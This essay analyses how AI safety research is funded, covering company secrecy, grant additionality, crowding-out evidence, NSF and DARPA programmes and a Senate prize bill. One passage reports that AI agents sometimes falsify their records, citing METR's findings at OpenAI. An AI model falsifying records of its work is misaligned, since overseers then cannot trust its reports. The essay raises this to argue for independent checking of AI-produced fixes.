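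Buyers and regulators lose the most when they can't check a company's claims. A company can say that its new model makes half as many serious errors without releasing the test, the answers or the failures. If it also withholds research that makes its products look bad, the published record will be too favourable even when every paper is accurate. For example, if ten teams test a model, four find a serious weakness, and the company publishes only the other six papers, a reader would conclude that nobody had found one.

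### Reasons to keep some research secret

Some defences work less well once attackers know about them. If a company explains exactly how its filter recognises a request for help with a weapon, attackers can rewrite the request until the filter misses it. The company could instead publish how often the filter fails and share the design privately with other developers, although the risk of a leak grows with every company that has it. Similarly, independent testers keep their questions secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

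Publishing can also make rivals' AI more capable. OpenAI published its InstructGPT method, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in 2022, and by 2025 other researchers had cited the paper about 13,000 times. People who think RLHF sped up a dangerous race have a reason to wish OpenAI hadn't published it. Foreign governments can read published papers too, which worries people who see AI as a matter of national security.

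Finally, a company may not do the research if it has to give the results away. Suppose a fix costs $5 million, saves the company $3 million in refunds, and wins it $4 million of business from rivals that lack it. The fix is worth $7 million to the company, so it pays for it. If the company had to publish at once, its rivals would copy the fix and the extra business would disappear. The fix would then be worth only $3 million, and the company would not pay for it. If it could wait six months and keep $2.5 million of the extra business, the fix would be worth $5.5 million and the company would go ahead. By that reasoning, a six-month delay like Google DeepMind's can be a sensible compromise for research that improves a product.

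The evidence that free riding reduces research is weaker than the theory suggests. Lucking and colleagues found that when a company's competitors had done 10% more research, the company's own research spending was about 5% higher relative to its sales. Companies seem to respond to rivals' research by doing more of their own, perhaps because they fear falling behind. But a promising new technology would also make them all spend more at once, so the figures don't prove that one company's research causes another's.

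None of these reasons covers everything that Google DeepMind reportedly held back. A paper showing that Gemini does worse than a rival's model gives attackers little help and competitors no new method. A paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's models might help attackers, but Google DeepMind could tell OpenAI privately, give it a few months to fix the weaknesses, and then publish.

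## Grants and public programmes: whether outside money adds research

Publishing a method helps every developer that can use it, but a funder can take credit only for research that would not have appeared without its grant. Economists call the share of a grant that pays for such research its additionality. This is the "additional share" in the formula for counterfactual impact.

### Three ways to lose part of a grant

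A company may cut its own research because a university is now doing the work. Another funder may see that the problem is already funded and move on. If only a few people can do the research, employers may end up paying the same people more.

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to university groups that study robustness, a field where total spending is already $100 million. For every dollar of the grant, companies cut their own robustness research by 30 cents and a government agency moves 20 cents to other subjects, so total spending rises by only $5 million, to $105 million. The extra demand for researchers then raises their pay by 1%. If all the money is spent on pay, the $105 million buys only as much research as about $104 million did before the grant.

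| What happens | Lost | Research still added |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation pays the grant | – | $10 million |
| Companies cut their own spending by 30% of the grant | $3 million | $7 million |
| The agency withdraws 20% of the grant | $2 million | $5 million |
| Pay rises by 1% across the field | $1 million | $4 million |

Additionality is 40% in this example, and all the percentages are invented. A 1% pay rise uses up a fifth of the money that was left, because every employer in the field has to pay it.

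Where the displaced money goes also matters. The public loses nothing if the agency spends its $2 million on an equally important safety problem. But if the companies spend their $3 million on making models more capable, people who fear a race would count that as harm. The argument that outside safety work cancels itself out depends on the companies spending the money this way.

Grants can also increase company spending. If the funded research shows that a method works, a company may spend more of its own money on it, and additionality can then exceed 100%.

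### Evidence from companies that received public money

Nobody has measured whether outside funding adds research in AI safety, but economists have studied the question in other fields for decades. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results. A third found that public money replaced company research on balance. This finding was more common in studies of individual firms or parts of firms (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14).

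Some of the results give an amount for each extra public dollar.

| Evidence | Change in company research per extra public dollar |
|---|---|
| Interviews with research executives at 25 firms, about energy research | +6 cents over two years |
| A comparison of industries | −8 cents |
| Another comparison of industries, which also modelled where public money goes | +7 to +74 cents |
| US totals, 1949–1981 (government contracts only) | +27 cents |

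The interviews also suggested that cuts in government funding affect companies' own research spending more than increases do. For each dollar less that the government spent, companies cut their own energy research by 44 cents over three years.

The worst result for public funding came from the economist Scott Wallsten, who studied American grants to small technology companies and found that the companies cut their own research by about a dollar for every dollar they received. David and colleagues suggest that this can happen because agencies want a high success rate, so they pick projects likely to make money, which companies have the most reason to pay for themselves. AI funders could make the same mistake by choosing the proposals that developers seem most eager to use.

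David and colleagues warn against settling the question by counting how many of their 33 results fall on each side. None came from a proper experiment, and a promising technology attracts both public and private money, which can make it look as if one caused the other.

### Scientists' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on pay, and that the number of scientists changes little when pay rises. Using American survey data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do a lot of defence work. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get these rises. A general boom in engineering is therefore an unlikely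 explanation.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, extra spending that seems to buy $10 million of research buys only $6.7 million to $7.7 million. Companies that receive no public money lose out too, because the spending raises researchers' pay, which these companies then have to match.

### Medical research and defence research

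The best evidence on university research comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses the way the NIH chooses grants. Committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in rank order until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally good, so which of them get funded is largely luck.

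Suppose ten applications from one research area fall close to the cutoff. We would expect about five to get funded. If seven do, the area has a windfall of two grants, or $3.2 million at the average grant size of $1.6 million. Azoulay and colleagues compared how many patents drug and biotechnology companies later produced in areas with larger and smaller windfalls, including patents that did not cite NIH research. If companies had cut their own research enough to cancel out the grants, the number of patents would not have risen.

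They estimated that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more company patents, with a wide 95% range from about zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison that doesn't rely on windfalls gave 3.2 patents, with a range of 2.5 to 4.0, but that figure is more likely to reflect well-funded research areas being more promising to begin with. Ouellette (2018), a law professor who reviewed the work in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, considers the lack of measurable crowding out one of its more secure findings. But the windfall estimate alone can't rule out that companies cut back their own research a good deal.

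About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. A company that studied only its own disease would have captured little of that benefit, which is a good reason for public funding. A funder who counts only the patents for the intended disease will also miss about half of them.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examined defence research using data on industries in several rich countries and on French companies. Governments raise military research budgets because of wars and terrorist attacks, not because a particular industry has promising ideas. The economists therefore calculated how much more each industry would have received if it had kept its usual share of the military research budget, and looked at what its companies did next. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to about 4.3% more company-funded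 research. Most of the increase came from hiring rather than higher pay.

The effect per dollar depends on how much the government already spends. If companies in an industry spend $100 million and the government spends $20 million, an extra $2 million of public money draws in $4.3 million from companies. If the government already spends $100 million, an extra $10 million is needed to draw in the same amount.

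### Why the results differ

A government contract pays a company to develop something the government wants to buy. The company might otherwise have paid for some of that work itself to win the contract, but it may also spend more of its own money because it expects further orders. A university grant doesn't pay for the company's own projects, so the company has less of its own spending to cut, though useful results may take years to reach it. One study in David and colleagues' review found that drug companies increased their own research six to eight years after public basic research increased.

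Economists also measure research in different ways, some by spending and others by patents. If researchers' pay rises by 5% and companies keep the same staff, their research spending goes up by 5% but they do no more research. David and colleagues think this may partly explain why studies of whole countries look more favourable to public funding than studies of single firms. Counting patents avoids that problem, but a company can produce as many patents as before with less of its own money if public research has made its work easier.

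The effect on pay should shrink over time as higher pay draws more people into the field. The economist Paul Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001) that governments had spent too much on hiring scientists and too little on training them. For AI safety, a grant that trains ten new researchers may therefore add more research than one that hires ten people away from other safety teams.

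Nearly all this evidence concerns research that companies wanted, since it led to drugs, aircraft or patents. It is therefore good evidence against a general rule that public money replaces private money. It is weaker evidence about research that no company wants, where public money has less company money to displace but is also less likely to attract any.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

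In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a grant programme for AI safety with the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and its main donor, Good Ventures. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years to American universities and non-profit research organisations. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

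The rules excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving accuracy on standard tasks. This exclusion resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's safety-capabilities criterion, and it kept out much of the work that companies already do for their customers. But the rules also excluded defences against attackers, even though resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with general capability in Ren and colleagues' tests.

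Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. How much safety research this money added depends first on what NSF would have done without it. The table assumes NSF supplied the other $15 million.

| What NSF would have done alone | Safety research added by the $5 million |
|---|---|
| Run the full $20 million programme | None, since NSF has $5 million more for other research |
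| Run a $15 million programme | $5 million |
| Run no such programme | $20 million, of which $15 million comes from other research |

The third case is plausible, because a partner with money and a clear request can persuade an agency to take up a new subject. If it is what happened, the foundation got $4 of safety research for each dollar it gave, although total research in all subjects rose by only $5 million. NSF's planning papers from before 2023 would be the best evidence.

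Whether a grant adds research depends just as much on what the grantees would have done without it. NSF announced 11 projects in the first round, totalling $10.9 million. Professors who don't get a grant seldom stop working. They may apply to another programme, do the same project more slowly, or turn to a different problem.

The University of Virginia's grant funds a search for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails. Robotaxi companies have strong reasons to do the same in their own simulators, so the grant may add little for them, but a published method would help cities, insurers and smaller developers. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, are studying AI in power systems during rare events. A blackout hurts many people who have no say in which software the grid uses. But governments already pay for power grid research, so another agency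 might have funded the project.

The University of Wisconsin's project aims to detect data unlike what a model learned from, which is close to the out-of-distribution robustness that Critch expected companies to handle. A Harvard project aims for mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour. A company would have less reason to pay for the Harvard work because any product is probably years away.

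### What data would show

NSF requires annual and final reports on each project's accomplishments, staff and publications. These reports can show what the money paid for, but they cover only funded projects, so they can't show what would have happened without the grants. The first three-year grants came from proposals due in May 2023, so their final reports should appear soon.

The rejected applicants are more useful. NSF lets its partners see proposals and anonymous reviews, so the partners could identify teams that narrowly missed funding and find out whether those teams did the research anyway. NSF applicants also have to list their other grants and pending applications, so the files should show which teams had asked someone else to pay for the same project.

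The sample would be small. If 10 of 20 rejected teams had continued their projects, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such teams that would continue would be 27% to 73%. NSF officials also consider more than review scores, so teams that narrowly miss funding may differ from those that narrowly get it. Funders could fix this second problem by choosing at random among proposals that reviewers rate about equally.

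Two other effects would take longer to measure. Following up doctoral students could show whether the grants brought new people into safety research or paid people who were already there. Only the companies know whether they had already done similar work in private, but a funder could ask them in confidence before choosing what to fund, and compare their answers with what they publish later.

### Outside money beside company money

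No leading AI company publishes its total spending on safety research, so we can't calculate outside funders' share of the total. These are some of the sums that funders have announced.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| NSF and its partners, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million in two rounds |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals | About $40 million |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, at its 2025 launch | £15 million |
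| Google DeepMind, grants to outside researchers | $5 million to $15 million a year |
| OpenAI, gift to the UK fund | $7.5 million |

Companies probably spend far more on their own staff than the NSF programme's total of $5 million to $7 million a year. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), Anthropic may have committed about $75 million a year. But most of those engineers were protecting Anthropic's own systems, not doing research that others could use.

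A company's promises are weaker evidence of what it spends on research than its accounts are. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

Grants the size of the NSF programme can hardly raise pay across the AI industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, five times the programme's total funding. It is more likely that companies raise the cost of grant-funded research, since universities have to compete with them for experienced safety researchers. Grants could still push up pay at non-profit safety organisations, which are a much smaller group.

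A small budget can add a lot if it funds work that companies avoid. Delaney and Guest argue in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps* that governments and philanthropists should fill those gaps.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is a newer American programme run by NSF, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says companies neglect some research problems in interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack because these "lack immediate commercial payoff". According to the report, the programme will complement companies' research instead of duplicating it, and will make the problems less risky for companies to invest in later.

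Universities lead the projects, and companies provide models and computing power. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* puts projects at about $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. Participants would share the results, preferably under open-source licences. The first round of funding has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the programme has since added a fourth subject, AI assurance.

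Some problems on DARPA's list have little commercial value, such as stopping an AI agent from leaking secrets between different levels of military classification. The June 2026 report also lists secure sandboxes for AI agents among the neglected problems, but OpenAI has worked on its own sandboxes since the Hugging Face break-in that July. A grant for better ones probably added more in June than it would now. DARPA plans to revise its list every six months, which should help if it also removes problems that companies have taken up.

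Eight leading AI companies took part in the workshop that helped choose the problems. They know what is technically hard and what they already have, so their advice can prevent duplication. But they have a reason to recommend research they would otherwise pay for themselves. DARPA could ask each company to state in confidence what it plans to spend on each problem over the next two years, and give priority to the problems with the smallest total planned spending.

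If the armed forces plan to buy AI that meets strict reliability standards, suppliers have a reason to pay for reliability research to win the contracts. David and colleagues warn that public money spent on the same research could replace the suppliers' own spending.

### The Senate bill and the case for federal money

The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336), a U.S. Senate bill, would have the Department of Homeland Security run at least two prize competitions, one on interpretability and one on resistance to attack. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025. It authorises $10 million for 2026 to 2030, about $2 million a year, but Congress would still have to approve the money separately. AIP's page tracking the bill lists no action since its introduction.

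A prize costs the government little if nobody succeeds, but it can pay for work that is already finished. Entries to the robustness competition must be capable models that resist attack in at least one high-risk use. A developer could win with a model it had built for its customers and collect the prize for research it had already paid for. The judges would have to consider how practical and widely useful an entry is, but the bill doesn't require them to consider whether the entrant would have done the work anyway. It also doesn't require winners to publish their methods. If it did, even a prize for finished work would be useful to other developers.

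An earlier proposal, Senator Brian Schatz's amendment to a defence bill, called for DARPA to study AI reliability and share its findings with other scientists unless doing so would harm national security (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence Reliability Research for Defense*).

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that supports both S. 3336 and AI Forge. It calls the science of AI assurance a collective good that the market will not supply fast enough for the risky uses companies and governments already have in mind. It says this is because companies put their money into the race for better models and because the research is unusually hard.

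ARI is right to focus on speed, but it doesn't estimate how long companies would take alone or how much sooner federal money would bring results. The difficulty of the research is also a weaker reason for public funding than the race. If nobody knows how to solve a problem, a public grant may fail just as a company project would. Difficulty favours public funding mainly when success would be valuable to many people but too uncertain or too distant for one company to pay for.

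ARI cites NIH as proof that public research can increase patents without crowding out companies. Azoulay and colleagues' findings support this, but less firmly than ARI suggests, because the range around their windfall estimate is wide. NIH also funds a field in which companies can patent the drugs that follow from a discovery and charge patients for them. Few AI customers would pay a developer more for adopting a better way to investigate accidents.

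Its other example, the Human Genome Project, is less clear-cut. A private company, Celera, produced a draft of the genome at about the same time as the public project, so public money may not have brought the sequence much sooner. But the public project put its data online for free, while Celera restricted access to its data. The economist Heidi Williams later found 20 to 30% less follow-up research and product development on genes that Celera had restricted. A funder can therefore add something by making results free to use, even when a company would do the same research just as soon.

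### When AI systems do the research

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems doing research had mitigated all ten alignment failures they were given. If companies can fix such failures by running more copies of a model, grants that pay people to do similar work could become easier to replace.

Ten successes are a good result but a small sample. A system with a true success rate of 74% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The tasks also used failures that someone had already identified. Better repair tools would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack while OpenAI's staff were overlooking the warning signs.

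Automating research makes some grants unnecessary and others much better value, depending on whether companies gain enough from a fix to pay for it themselves. Suppose a fix used to cost $5 million in researchers' time, and AI systems can now find it for $500,000. A company that gains $3 million from the fix would not have paid before but will now, so the fix no longer needs a grant. A company that gains only $100,000 still won't pay, but a funder can now buy the fix for a tenth of the old price, so $10 million pays for twenty such fixes instead of two.

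Long grants face the greatest risk that AI systems will find the result first. A four-year project that starts today could produce a result that AI systems would have found in its first year, so it would save no time. AI Forge's one-year limit reduces that risk. If the best research systems stay inside companies, universities will fall behind on every problem that AI can work on, so AI Forge's plan to give them leading models and computing power could add more than the cash.

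Somebody also has to check the results, because AI agents sometimes falsify their records, as METR found at OpenAI. If AI systems produce a hundred proposed fixes a month, there may not be enough people who can tell which ones work. Preferably, these people wouldn't work for the company that wants to release the model. Grants for this checking are harder to replace than grants for the fixes.

### Tests for a funder

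The table applies six questions to two hypothetical grants of $2 million each. One would pay a university group to develop a public method for working out why an AI agent failed, using only records of what it did (AI Forge lists a similar problem). The other would pay for a new training method that reduces chatbots' factual errors.

| Question | Tracing agents' failures | Reducing factual errors |
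|---|---|---|
| Would companies do this within two years? | They would investigate their own incidents, but have little reason to publish a method that could be used against them in court | Yes, several already do |
| Who suffers if nobody does it? | Often people outside the company | Mostly customers, who can complain or leave |
| Would another funder pay? | Possibly AI Forge, so the funder should ask first | Probably, since accuracy interests many funders |
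| Whose time does the money buy? | New doctoral students and accident investigators from other industries | Two researchers already working on the problem elsewhere |
| Could AI systems do it before the grant ends? | Partly, but people must obtain the records and settle disputed cases | Probably, because a test can score every attempt |
| Who could use the result? | Courts, insurers, regulators and any developer | Mainly developers without a good method of their own |

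Only the grant for tracing failures passes. If a funder expected 70% of that project to be additional and 10% of the other, the first grant would buy $1.4 million of new research and the second $200,000. These percentages are guesses, but the funder can write them down before deciding and check them against what the rejected applicants do over the next two years.

The grant that passes could still achieve nothing if companies refuse to share their records. The funder could first pay the group $200,000 to negotiate access and test the method on incidents that are already public. It could then release the other $1.8 million only if at least two developers agree to provide records.
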